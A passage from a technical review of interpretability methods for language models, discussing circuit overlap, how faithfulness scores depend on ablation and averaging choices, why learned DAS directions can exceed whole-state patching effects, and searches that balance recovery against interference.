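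Chen and colleagues reply that matching the whole distribution forces the search to keep edges irrelevant to the task, which makes the circuits look more stable than they are. This objection is reasonable if the task is only to rank two names, but less convincing if the aim is to explain the model's behaviour on those prompts, because the discarded edges affect that behaviour. Matching the whole distribution doesn't produce a unique circuit either, since two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.34 share only about half their edges.

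### The theoretical argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that low-overlap circuits should exist. They assume each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. A large model has so many possible circuits that some of these sums must be nearly equal.

Suppose every circuit has s edges, no edge changes any output number by more than B, and two values count as equal if they differ by at most δ. For D output numbers, the possible results fall into at most

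K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

bins. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must share a bin. For example, there are about 10²¹⁶⁹ ways to choose 1,158 of 32,500 edges. If B equals δ and each prompt contributes one output number, this guarantees a match on up to about 640 prompts. A stronger counting condition guarantees that some matching pair also has low overlap.

The matching circuits produce nearly the same output as each other, but their output may differ from the full model's. Two circuits that both fail at the task would also match. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the circuits stay close to the full model. Its formal statement also assumes that two low-overlap sets with matching effects exist, so it shows what follows from redundancy in a model but does not prove that GPT-2 has it. The assumption of fixed contributions is also doubtful here, because it relies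 on a linear approximation around the full model, and A and B each leave out about 96% of the edges.

### What a transfer test can decide

Rai and colleagues infer several mechanisms from failed transfer, while Bayat Makou and colleagues infer one from successful transfer. Their results are compatible because they changed different features of the input. Rai and colleagues varied the syntax, complexity and subject matter of prompts across 136 pairs, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied word frequency. Their findings agree where their tasks are similar. Every sequence-completion pair in Rai and colleagues' study transferred both ways, and sequence completion requires copying, as does the task Bayat Makou and colleagues studied.

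A successful transfer doesn't by itself mean that two conditions use the same mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that component-level circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap heavily. In the Gemma-2 models, one method returned identical circuits for IOI and a Boolean logic task. A transfer may therefore succeed because the circuit contains components that many tasks need. A useful test should include a circuit from another task as a control, and that circuit should fail to transfer.

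Transfer can also fail in one direction because the circuits differ in size. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the other circuits' edges. On subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Rai and colleagues fixed the circuit size, so size can't explain their one-way results.

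It would be evidence for several mechanisms if circuits found in each condition failed in the other, while circuits from repeated searches within each condition still transferred. The evidence would be stronger if removing certain parts of the intact model broke one condition but not the other, as in the two-rule control. It would be evidence for one mechanism with many circuits if circuits transferred as well between conditions as between repeated searches, even when their edges differed. Repeating each search on the IOI and entity-binding variants would therefore help show which of their failures reflect different mechanisms.

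Testing transfer between conditions can't settle the claim by Chen and colleagues, because their circuits already perform the same task on the same prompts. Their claim has to be tested by removing edges from the intact model, preferably using counterfactual activations instead of zeros. If circuits A and B are independent routes, the model should still work without the edges found only in A, or without those found only in B, but fail without both sets.

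## How much of a measured effect comes from the measure itself

The choice between zeros and counterfactual activations affects the score of any circuit, not only the low-overlap pairs that Chen and colleagues found. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept published circuits fixed and changed only the scoring method. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

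### One circuit, several scores

Miller and colleagues' main case was the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. Like source-level evaluation, this leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, the median score rose to well over 100%. The extra connections that head ablation left intact had probably been lowering the logit difference.

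The score also depended on the choice of activations and prompts. Using activations from single prompts gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for ablations of heads. Averaging over more prompts raised the score. Prompts that mention the repeated name first scored higher than those that mention it second.

In a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays, using activations from other prompts instead of averages as replacements reduced accuracy to 0%. Guessing among the three sports would give 33%, but each replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so it pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer.

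Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. One of them computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". An edge from its input to an attention head carries only the characters' positions, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which deletes the positions, but not under resampling, which leaves them unchanged. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods that resample, but used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and none of the methods fully recovered it. All three succeeded once Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the answer and made every method work on edges.

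Neither circuit is wrong. They differ in whether the task includes working out the positions or starts with the positions given. A faithfulness score therefore describes the network only with respect to the task as the ablation defines it.

### Averaging before or after dividing

Even with the ablation settled, there are two ways to combine prompts into one percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 0.2. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, which here gives

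(4 + 0.2) / (4 + 1) = 84%

Dividing before averaging gives 100% on one prompt and 20% on the other, for an average of 60%. The ratio of means is higher because it weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so the first prompt counts four times as much as the second.

Dividing before averaging can also give the higher score. If the circuit had scored 3 on the second prompt instead of 0.2, the ratio of means would be 140% and the mean of ratios 200%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, which recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference on some prompts. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that researchers should report the worst case as well as the average.

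Wu and colleagues think the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They measured |1 − f|, the distance of a circuit's faithfulness from 1, on single prompts. On one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, this distance was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges but rose to about 80 when they added more edges. The full model's effect on such prompts was close to zero, so dividing by it turned a small gap between circuit and model into a huge score. Before the division, the gap was generally smaller on these prompts than on prompts where the full model's effect was strong.

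Their explanation also covers why the relative error grows. When the model responds more strongly to a prompt, its most important edges contribute much more, while the contribution of the many weak edges barely changes. In an invented example, the edges in a circuit contribute 4 on a strong prompt and 0.10 on a weak one, and the omitted edges contribute −0.09 on both. The full model's effects are then 3.91 and 0.01, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1.02 on the strong prompt and 10 on the weak one.

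The pattern generally held across two small models and three tasks. On Greater-Than, however, the undivided gap rose and then fell as the effect grew stronger. Wu and colleagues excluded the upper 30% of each template's range from their trend test. Small denominators also explain scores of 10,000% better than they explain the spread among typical IOI prompts, where the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

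Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means, partly because it tolerates errors on weak prompts and partly because circuit searches also add up edge scores over prompts before choosing edges. But the ratio of means lets errors on different prompts cancel. If the full model scores 4 and 1 and the circuit scores 2 and 3, the ratio is 100%, although the circuit is off by 2 on both prompts. The average absolute difference between the scores would reveal these errors, and because it isn't divided by the full model's score, it wouldn't become very large on weak prompts.

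### When a part does more than the whole

In these cases a researcher chooses the measure and the components stay the same. Some methods also train the intervention itself, so the objective influences what gets patched. The best known is DAS, the baseline in the second track of the MIB competition. It starts from two prompts, a base and a source. At some place in the model, let Δ be the source run's state minus the base run's state. DAS learns a direction d of length 1 and replaces only the part of the base state that lies along it:

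patched state = base state + (d · Δ) d

Training adjusts the direction d, with the model's weights frozen, until the patched model gives the source prompt's answer. A large change in the output then counts as evidence that the model stores the relevant variable along d.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from a puzzle in published results. One learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state does, even though the state includes that direction. The paper uses whole-state patching as its reference because this method involves no training, so the effect must come from the network.

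The unit of measurement is the total effect T, the change in the log odds of the source answer over the base answer when the whole prompt is replaced. Patching the whole state at the readout, the last state before the model computes its logits, gives exactly T because nothing else feeds into the output. Earlier in the network, patching one position usually gives a different amount, G, which has to be measured.

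To see how a part can exceed the whole, let w be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state. Adding a small vector v to the state changes the log odds by about w · v. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it ignores any curvature. Copying the whole state adds Δ, and copying one direction adds (d · Δ) d, so the effects are

whole state: w · Δ

one direction: (w · d)(d · Δ)

Now take a full set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, all at right angles to each other. Adding up the parts of Δ along them gives back Δ, and therefore

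w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + …

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the total only if the effects of the other parts add up to a negative number.

Take a state with two entries, a change Δ = (3, −1) and a gradient w = (1, 1). The whole state gives 3 − 1 = 2. The first axis alone gives 3 and the second gives −1. But the first axis isn't the best direction. If d lies between w and Δ, its effect is the product of their lengths and the cosines of the two angles that d makes with them. This product is largest when d is halfway between them, where it equals

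½ (w · Δ + |w| |Δ|) = ½ (2 + √20) ≈ 3.24

The direction at right angles to this one gives −1.24, so the sum is still 2.

Patching along the best direction adds about (2.62, 0.62) to the state. Switching to the source prompt lowers the second entry by 1, but the patch raises it by 0.62. Part of the larger effect therefore comes from a change to the state that switching prompts doesn't produce, so the larger effect is not evidence that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

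When one direction has to serve many prompt pairs, the calculation uses the average change across them. If the pairs share one gradient direction, the best single direction gives ½ (1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the average change. In tasks with only two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the readout, which gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole-state effect. Before training anything, they used the angle to predict the largest effect that any direction could reach, with a median error of 2–6% per model.

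### Replacing only the training objective

The network limits which effects are possible, and training selects among them according to the objective. Some objectives always reward a larger effect. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for DAS, does so until the model is nearly certain of the source answer. In the example with two entries, such an objective would push the direction towards an effect of 3.24. An objective that aims at a target, such as the squared distance from an effect of 2, does not reward a larger effect than that.

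Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the readout in 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. They trained DAS from the same random starting directions and changed only the objective. Some direction could exceed T in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS trained on cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.64–3.00 times T, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to minimise the squared distance between the effect and each pair's T, the effect differed from T by a median of 3%.

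The 28 exceptions, the combinations where cross-entropy fell short, support the explanation. All but one involved sentences whose base answer was "ever", which the models gave a probability of about 0.5%. Cross-entropy barely improves when an unlikely answer becomes even less likely, so training missed that part of the possible gain.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites inside six small models, where a site is the end of one region of the sentence at one layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of these sites. With T as the target, DAS still overshot, because most sites carry only part of T. When the target was the site's own G, the learned effect stayed close to G.

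That last result follows partly from the training, since a method trained to reproduce G should end up near G. It shows that the objective controls the size of the effect, but not that the new direction is the right one. In the two-entry example, patching along Δ and patching along w both give exactly 2, although the two directions are 63° apart.

A comparison of untrained directions is stronger evidence that the excess comes from the choice of direction. Outside IOI, patching along the average difference between the two classes of prompt gave 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole state, summed over sites, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times, as expected from the geometry.

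### Effects where the whole state has none

Patching along a learned direction can also have an effect where patching the whole state has none. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), patching the whole state gives 0, because the output doesn't depend on the entry that changes. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w still gives 0.5. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2024) called this an illusion, in which a patch uses a change that doesn't affect the output to activate a pathway that the prompts leave dormant.

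Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the whole state at each site both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and used the larger result as the reference to avoid missing a real effect. At 4,300 sites, this reference was not significantly above zero, but cross-entropy DAS was. Most of the effects were small (median 0.04 T), though one in ten exceeded 0.43 T.

Many of them depend on attention. A patch can make later heads attend more to the patched position and pick up information they would normally ignore. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by freezing attention, so that every later head used its attention weights from the unpatched run. Freezing removed 75% of the summed DAS effect at these sites. When the whole state was patched, 90% of the effect summed across all sites remained after freezing.

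Researchers disagree about whether such effects are illusions, and some have argued that they can reveal real causal structure that the prompts don't activate. The measurements can't settle this, but they do show that a map of learned effects marks where someone could change the model's output, which includes more places than the model normally uses to produce it.

### The CausalGym ranking

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, ranks localisation methods by how far their patches move the log odds on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS came first, and CausalGym reports that it consistently finds the most causally effective features. The benchmark also includes whole-state patching as a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by this baseline and found that DAS scored a median of 2.1–3.1 times the baseline at every model size, while the other methods rarely exceeded it.

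They found that the released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the base and source prompts. This matters on 19 tasks, where the two prompts can differ in length. They corrected the error and reran those tasks on five model sizes. Relative to whole-state patching, the scores changed as follows.

| Method | As released | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.58–0.78 | 0.96–0.98 |
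| Linear probes | not given | 0.96–1.00 |
| DAS, retrained | not given | 1.9–3.7 |

The error had made the simpler methods look worse than they are, but it didn't create DAS's lead. To find out where the lead comes from, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models. At the places where DAS did best, it exceeded whole-state patching by 1.02–1.08 times the gap between the two methods' benchmark scores. This excess accounts for DAS's entire lead, so the lead doesn't come from DAS finding better places that the baseline missed.

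CausalGym's control supports the same conclusion. The benchmark also reports selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on a task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

CausalGym found that, when Pythia-1b handles sentences where "no" permits a later "any", the information moves from "no" to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. In the re-analysis, whole-state patching showed the same path. But in layers 6 to 8, DAS still reported 1.1–1.4 T at "no", where whole-state patching gave at most 0.06 T. Someone reading only the DAS map might conclude that the model could still use the information at that word.

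In another published result, a sentiment direction scored 109.8%, where the whole state scores exactly 100%. A rerun gave 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0–137.4%. Because this range includes 100%, the result is only weak evidence that the direction scores higher than the whole state.

Benchmarks that count correct answers, including MIB's track for locating variables, can hide the excess. If whole-state patching already produces the right answer on every prompt, a direction with three times the effect gets the same score. At the readout, DAS and whole-state patching were both right on every test pair in 317 of the 1,103 cases where the effect of DAS exceeded T.

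### Other explanations for the excess

The whole state might have a smaller effect because it contains a second feature that works against the first. In the example with two entries, the first axis adds 3 and the second subtracts 1, and both could be real features. CausalGym's agreement tasks make this plausible because they change the noun as well as its number, for instance from "senators" to "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task, with median effects of 1.20–2.14 T, compared with 1.17–2.09 T on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. These pairs can't separate number from other features of the plural form, but they rule out the change of noun, which was the most obvious candidate for the second feature.

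For sites inside the network, they reply to this objection that if two features cancel, the output receives only the net effect, which is what whole-state patching measures. This is right if the question is how much a site passes on in total. It is less helpful for finding a variable, because a site could contain a mechanism that matters and another that opposes it. Whole-state patching would then measure little or no effect, much as a circuit's total effect hides the heads that make the right answer less likely.

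Overfitting to the training prompts explains little of the excess. DAS also exceeded T on IOI templates it had not seen, in all 13 models tested with two names. A shift that every prompt shares passes this kind of test whether or not the network normally produces it. But on more distant test data, where a sentiment direction trained on movie reviews was applied to other templates, some direction could still exceed T in only 60 of 121 cases, and DAS did so in 54 of those.

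Unfinished training doesn't explain the excess either, since ten passes through the data gave much the same result as one. The restriction to a single direction doesn't explain it, because the excess remained in nearly every case when Tanyel and Ayvaz let DAS learn up to 64 directions at the readout. On IOI with twenty names, the excess appeared only with more than one direction, because no single direction could work for so many different pairs of answers.

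### A reference for every learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of the whole state at the same site, alone and with one other region, and give an uncertainty interval for the larger result.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
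3. If the whole state has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention frozen. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. The table shows the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B for the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and, in the last row, for a sentence about a doctor and a vaccination. All effects are given as multiples of T.

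| Site | DAS | Whole state | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

Ranked by DAS alone, "cherished" at layer 10 looks like a better location than "sweet" at layer 8, but ranking by the whole state reverses the order. In the last two rows, freezing attention changes little or nothing, so attention isn't the only source of excess. The ratio is less informative below 1, because the reference may include a second region that the learned patch didn't touch.

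The check compares measured effects, so it doesn't depend on the first-order theory, which has clear limits. At the readout, the theory's estimate for the whole state was within a median of 4% of T in every model except Gemma-2-9B. That model squashes its logits before the output, and the largest effect of a single direction exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks. With the squashing removed, this happened in none of them. Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, which responds to a patch very non-linearly. The theory therefore explains why an excess can occur there but doesn't limit its size.

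The sum rule also requires the directions to be at right angles to each other. It doesn't cover the non-linear functions that beat DAS in the competition built on MIB. Researchers can still compare the effects of these functions with the effect of the whole state. This would show whether the higher scores include effects that the network doesn't produce by itself.

Because the reference replaces only the last token of a region and combines at most two regions, it can miss effects that the network itself produces through earlier tokens or through three regions together. A site with no measured whole-state effect may still contribute in one of these ways.

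## Whether several objectives can be combined in one search

Researchers who localise a behaviour to change it usually want the rest of the model's behaviour to stay the same. For example, removing the heads that contribute to gender bias is little use if the model can no longer write coherent text. The search therefore has two objectives. A patch should have high recovery, meaning it produces much of the wanted effect, and low interference, meaning it causes little change in behaviour the researcher wants to keep.

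There are four common ways to handle two such objectives:

- A weighted sum subtracts b times the interference from the recovery and selects the option with the highest result.
- A constraint sets a limit on interference and selects the option with the highest recovery within that limit.
- Separate searches find the best components for each objective, and the researcher compares or combines the results afterwards.
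- An undominated set, or Pareto front, leaves out an option only if another is at least as good on every count and better on one. The researcher then chooses from what remains.

The following invented example has three components.

| Component | Recovery | Interference | Weighted sum, b = 0.2 | Weighted sum, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
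| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

A and B tie when 0.50 − 0.40b = 0.35 − 0.02b, which gives b = 0.15/0.38, or about 0.39. The weighted sum selects A below that value and B above it. It never selects C, because B has higher recovery and lower interference than C. The undominated set is therefore A and B, and a limit of 0.1 on interference would select B.

Separate searches are less helpful here because both could miss a component like B, which is good but not best at producing the effect. A search for recovery alone returns A, and in a real network a search for low interference alone would mostly return components that do nothing.

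### A compromise that no weight selects

A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable option. Suppose the choice is between three sets of components: D, with a recovery of 1 and an interference of 1, E, with 0.4 and 0.5, and F, with 0 and 0. Their weighted sums are

D: 1 − b

E: 0.4 − 0.5b

F: 0

E beats D only if b is above 1.2, and it beats F only if b is below 0.8. No value of b satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects E, although neither of the other sets dominates it. This happens because E lies below the straight line between D and F. At an interference of 0.5, the line has a recovery of 0.5, and E has only 0.4. Limiting interference to 0.5 does select E.

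This matters for mask learning, because researchers often state a constraint and then train on a weighted sum. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, define the best circuit as the smallest one whose loss exceeds the full model's by no more than a fixed tolerance. But their training minimises

(1 − λ) · (faithfulness loss + task loss) + λ · size

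Yan and colleagues similarly tuned their penalties until the number of components fell to the limit. Such tuning can satisfy a limit, but it may skip sets like E.

Haider and colleagues' results for IOI in GPT-2 also show that two measures of success can conflict. The Edge Pruning circuit stayed closest to the full model's output distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.17, and had a logit difference of 3.6. The DiscoGP circuit had a much larger logit difference, 8.8, but its divergence was 6.7. Haider and colleagues' own circuit fell in between, with a divergence of 0.47 and a logit difference of 5.0. No circuit beats another on both measures, so the best one depends on how much each measure matters to the researcher.

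### An early search with two requirements

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, added several requirements together in one search. They gave LLaMA-13B short arithmetic problems that assign values to variables and require a result such as x + y. They looked for the components that copy the value of x to the last token, before the model does the calculation.

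Two requirements define these components. If the patch comes from a prompt with a different value of x, the answer should change to that prompt's answer. If it comes from a prompt with a different operation, such as minus instead of plus, the answer should stay the same, because copying x doesn't depend on the operation. Each requirement has its own loss, and the search minimises the sum of the two losses plus a penalty on the number of patched components. The candidates were 1,640 heads and MLP blocks.

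| Requirements in the search | Answer changes with the value | Answer stays when the operation changes | Components found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 18% | 91% | – |
| Value only | 93% | 11% | Ten MLP blocks, mostly in late layers |
| Value and operation | 84% | 82% | Nine heads in middle layers and one MLP block |

The two searches have only one component in common, MLP block 27, which gives an overlap of 1/19, or about 0.05. Davies and colleagues suggest that the late MLP blocks write the finished answer. Patching them would then change the answer whatever had changed in the prompt, which satisfies the requirement about the value but not the one about the operation. The 11% in the second row is chance level, because Davies and colleagues scored only the first digit of the answer and made the digits 1 to 9 equally common.

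The components found with both requirements also worked on multiplication, which was not in the search data, with scores of 84% and 91%. This is good evidence that adding an objective can move the location as well as refine it, but it comes from one model and only 90 test examples. Davies and colleagues also gave both requirements the same weight, so the experiment doesn't show how gradually the selection would move from the late MLP blocks to the middle heads as the weight changed.

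### Locating what fine-tuning added

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, includes interference in the definition of what a search should find. The aim is to explain the difference between a base model and a specialist, which is a copy of it fine-tuned on one domain. Instead of patching between two prompts, Asiaee runs both models on the same prompt and copies some of the specialist's activations into the base model. The ideal set of components S maximises

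recovery(S) − β · interference(S) − λ · cost(S)

Recovery is the average rise in the base model's score on the specialist's domain. Interference is the average absolute change in its score on other domains, so an improvement there counts against S as much as an equal decline. Cost can be the number of components or the computation they require.

This formula can favour a set of components that doesn't fully explain the fine-tuning. Asiaee proves that if fine-tuning changed only certain components, patching all of them reproduces the specialist exactly. Their interference then equals the specialist's change on other domains. If that change is large, a high β can exclude components that fine-tuning altered. β therefore determines whether the search targets everything that fine-tuning changed or only changes specific to the domain.

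Asiaee first fine-tuned only three of the 16 heads in a small transformer, to test patching where the correct heads were known. The heads chosen by a greedy search had an average overlap of 0.90 with these three planted heads. Choosing the heads whose activations had changed most gave an overlap of 1.00. Asiaee then turned three other heads into decoys by copying the planted heads into them and scaling the copies' outputs down to 5%. The decoys' activations changed a lot but had little effect, and the overlap fell to 0.48 for the activation method and 0.80 for the greedy search.

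Patching each head alone and ranking the results gave an overlap of 0.60 without decoys and 0.64 with them. Asiaee used this method on language models, but the planted tests support it less strongly than they support the greedy search.

### Five components and the end of the answer

The language-model experiments used Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. Asiaee fine-tuned it separately on school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects (MMLU) and biomedical research questions (PubMedQA). The score is the average log-probability the model gives to the reference answer and the end-of-text marker. The next table shows how much of the specialist's gain came back when Asiaee patched the highest-ranked components.

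| Domain | Five components | Sixteen components | Share of the gain from the end marker | Accuracy, base and specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34% | 69% | 6% | 2.0%, 3.5% |
| MMLU | 93% | 98% | 89% | 22.7%, 23.9% |
| PubMedQA | 103% | 102% | 60–63% | 40.4%, 54.1% |

Patching all 408 components recovered 100–101% of the gain, so the percentages would barely change if they were calculated as shares of the gain that patching can recover. A single test with PubMedQA on the larger Pythia-1.4B gave a similar result, with five components recovering 94%.

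In the two domains where five components were enough, most of the gain came from learning to stop after the answer. The MMLU specialist was no more accurate than guessing among four options. The PubMedQA specialist answered "yes" 99.7% of the time and did no better than always giving the most common answer. These components therefore seem to carry a change in format and stopping, with little sign of new knowledge. On GSM8K, the gain came mostly from the text of the solution and was spread over many more components.

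### Whether interference affected the choice

Asiaee's experiments ranked components by recovery alone and measured interference afterwards, so in effect β was zero. This ranking gave a better trade-off between recovery and interference than ranking by activation change or choosing at random, but this result doesn't show which components a search with a positive β would have chosen.

The choice might well have been different on MMLU and PubMedQA. A component that makes the model stop after its answer probably does the same in the other domains, because answers in all three domains end with the same marker. The formula would count that effect as interference even if it improved the score. Asiaee could test this by repeating the selection with several values of β and reporting how much the resulting sets overlap.

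Such a search would have to measure whole sets of components, because their separate effects don't add up. On GSM8K, patching all the heads recovered 74% of the gain and patching all the MLP blocks made the base model worse by 161% of the gain, but patching both recovered 100%. Interference doesn't add up either. If one component raises the score on another domain by 0.2 and a second lowers it by 0.2, each has an interference of 0.2, but the two together may have none.

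### Training at the selected places

Asiaee also asked whether the selected places are good ones to train. This is a further objective, because a patch supplies the specialist's activations directly, while training has to find weights that produce them. Asiaee proved a bound showing that a locally trained model can do almost as well as the specialist if the patched model's outputs are close to the specialist's and local training can imitate the patched model. The experiments did not measure how well either condition holds.

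Asiaee compared trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. Asiaee placed them in a quarter, half or three quarters of Pythia-410M's 24 blocks, or in all the blocks at a lower rank, keeping the number of trainable weights the same. The table gives the average loss on test answers, where lower is better.

| Where the adapters went | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
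| Blocks chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random blocks | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Blocks whose weights had changed most | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| All blocks | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

On GSM8K, the blocks chosen by patching did worst of the five methods, one of which is not shown here. On the other two domains they had the lowest average loss, but their lead over random blocks was smaller than the variation between training runs. Asiaee also tried adapters in only one to three blocks, where placement should matter more, and again found no clear difference from random blocks.

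The comparison is an imperfect test of localisation because Asiaee chose the blocks using attention-head scores, even though MLP blocks often ranked among the top components. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a search for high recovery also finds the best places to train.

### Separate scores for change and preservation

Evaluating a search with two objectives requires two scores. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for this. One test patches part of the model's internal state for "Tokyo" into its state for "Paris", to change the continent but not the language. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

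The benchmark gives one score for changing the intended attribute and another for preserving the others, then averages them. The two scores tend to conflict. Patching a larger part of the state generally made the intended change more reliable but disturbed more of the other attributes.

Averaging the scores for change and preservation can give a useless patch a moderate score. If the model answers every test prompt correctly before patching, a patch that does nothing would score 0% for change and 100% for preservation, an average of 50%. A patch that changes every attribute would also average 50%. In Llama-2-7B, copying the whole state averaged only 40.5% on entities outside the training set, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a long list of mostly inactive features, averaged 48.6%. Both averages were lower than the 50% for leaving the model alone. *SAEBench* (2025),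 a later benchmark for sparse autoencoders, still averages the two scores.

Huang and colleagues also trained DAS on both objectives by summing the loss for changing the intended attribute and the average loss for preserving the others. This raised the combined score from 56.5% to 60.1% on new entities and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompt wordings. The same change raised a mask-learning method's scores by 1.5 and 4.1 percentage points, respectively.

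Some attributes remained hard to separate. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude also changed together. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, so the cause may lie in the model rather than in any one method. Results for attention heads were also mixed. The contrastive version of *Causal Head Gating* (2025) trained one mask to stop a model inferring a task from examples while keeping its ability to follow instructions for the task, and its success varied by task.

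A patch should sometimes change more than its target attribute. If it makes a model place Paris in Japan, a consistent model should also place Paris in Asia. A score that counts every change outside the target attribute as a failure would penalise the change of continent. Researchers therefore have to decide which consequences of the intended change are acceptable before they measure interference.

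*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) tests change and preservation on separate sets of prompts. It starts from a proposed algorithm with named variables, such as the carry digits in addition. It records how the output changes when a variable takes its value from another input, and does the same for candidate sites inside the network. It then matches variables to sites with similar effects using optimal transport, which pairs two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible.

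For each variable, a sensitivity test uses pairs of inputs with different values of that variable, and an invariance test uses pairs with the same value. Chang and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations mixed the two kinds of pair. A method that finds nothing can score well on such a mixture. If 90 of 100 pairs have the same value, a method that changes nothing is correct on those 90.

In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, PLOT scored at least 0.99 on both the invariance and sensitivity tests for both variables, so its high average reflects strong results on each test. For binary addition, the main results give only the average of the two tests, which was 0.767 for the weakest version of PLOT. That could mean about 0.77 on each test, or 1.00 on invariance and 0.53 on sensitivity, which would be very different results for someone trying to change a carry digit.

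Separate scores also help only if the search uses them. When Chang and colleagues located variables in Gemma-2-2B, they tuned the patch's size and strength only on pairs that changed the variable, not on pairs that left it fixed.

### Reducing bias without losing general ability

Gender bias and general language ability are a natural pair of conflicting objectives. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, searched for attention heads to remove under each objective alone and under both together. Their bias score measures how much the toxicity of generated text differs between prompts about different gender groups. They measured general ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. The combined search minimises

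ε · bias + (1 − ε) · perplexity

Testing the removal of one set of attention heads from Llama-2-7B took about 13 minutes, so the search used small networks trained to predict bias and perplexity from the list of removed heads. It could then test about 2,900 sets a second. Each cell below gives the pruned model's bias, then its perplexity.

| Model | Before pruning | Search on bias | Search on perplexity | Search on both |
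|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.402, 43.6 | 0.245, 80.7 | 0.415, 43.5 | 0.233, 52.1 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399, 35.6 | 0.196, 20 million | 0.350, 39.4 | 0.236, 41.9 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435, 17.4 | 0.249, 21.7 | 0.420, 18.3 | 0.282, 18.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.400, 6.8 | 0.370, 7.5 | 0.405, 6.7 | 0.317, 7.2 |

Bias alone is a poor objective, as the results for GPT-Neo 125M show. Searching for low bias alone reached the lowest bias in the table by destroying the model's ability to predict text. Dasu and colleagues note that meaningless text has low bias by default. Adding perplexity to the objective avoided this, with slightly higher bias.

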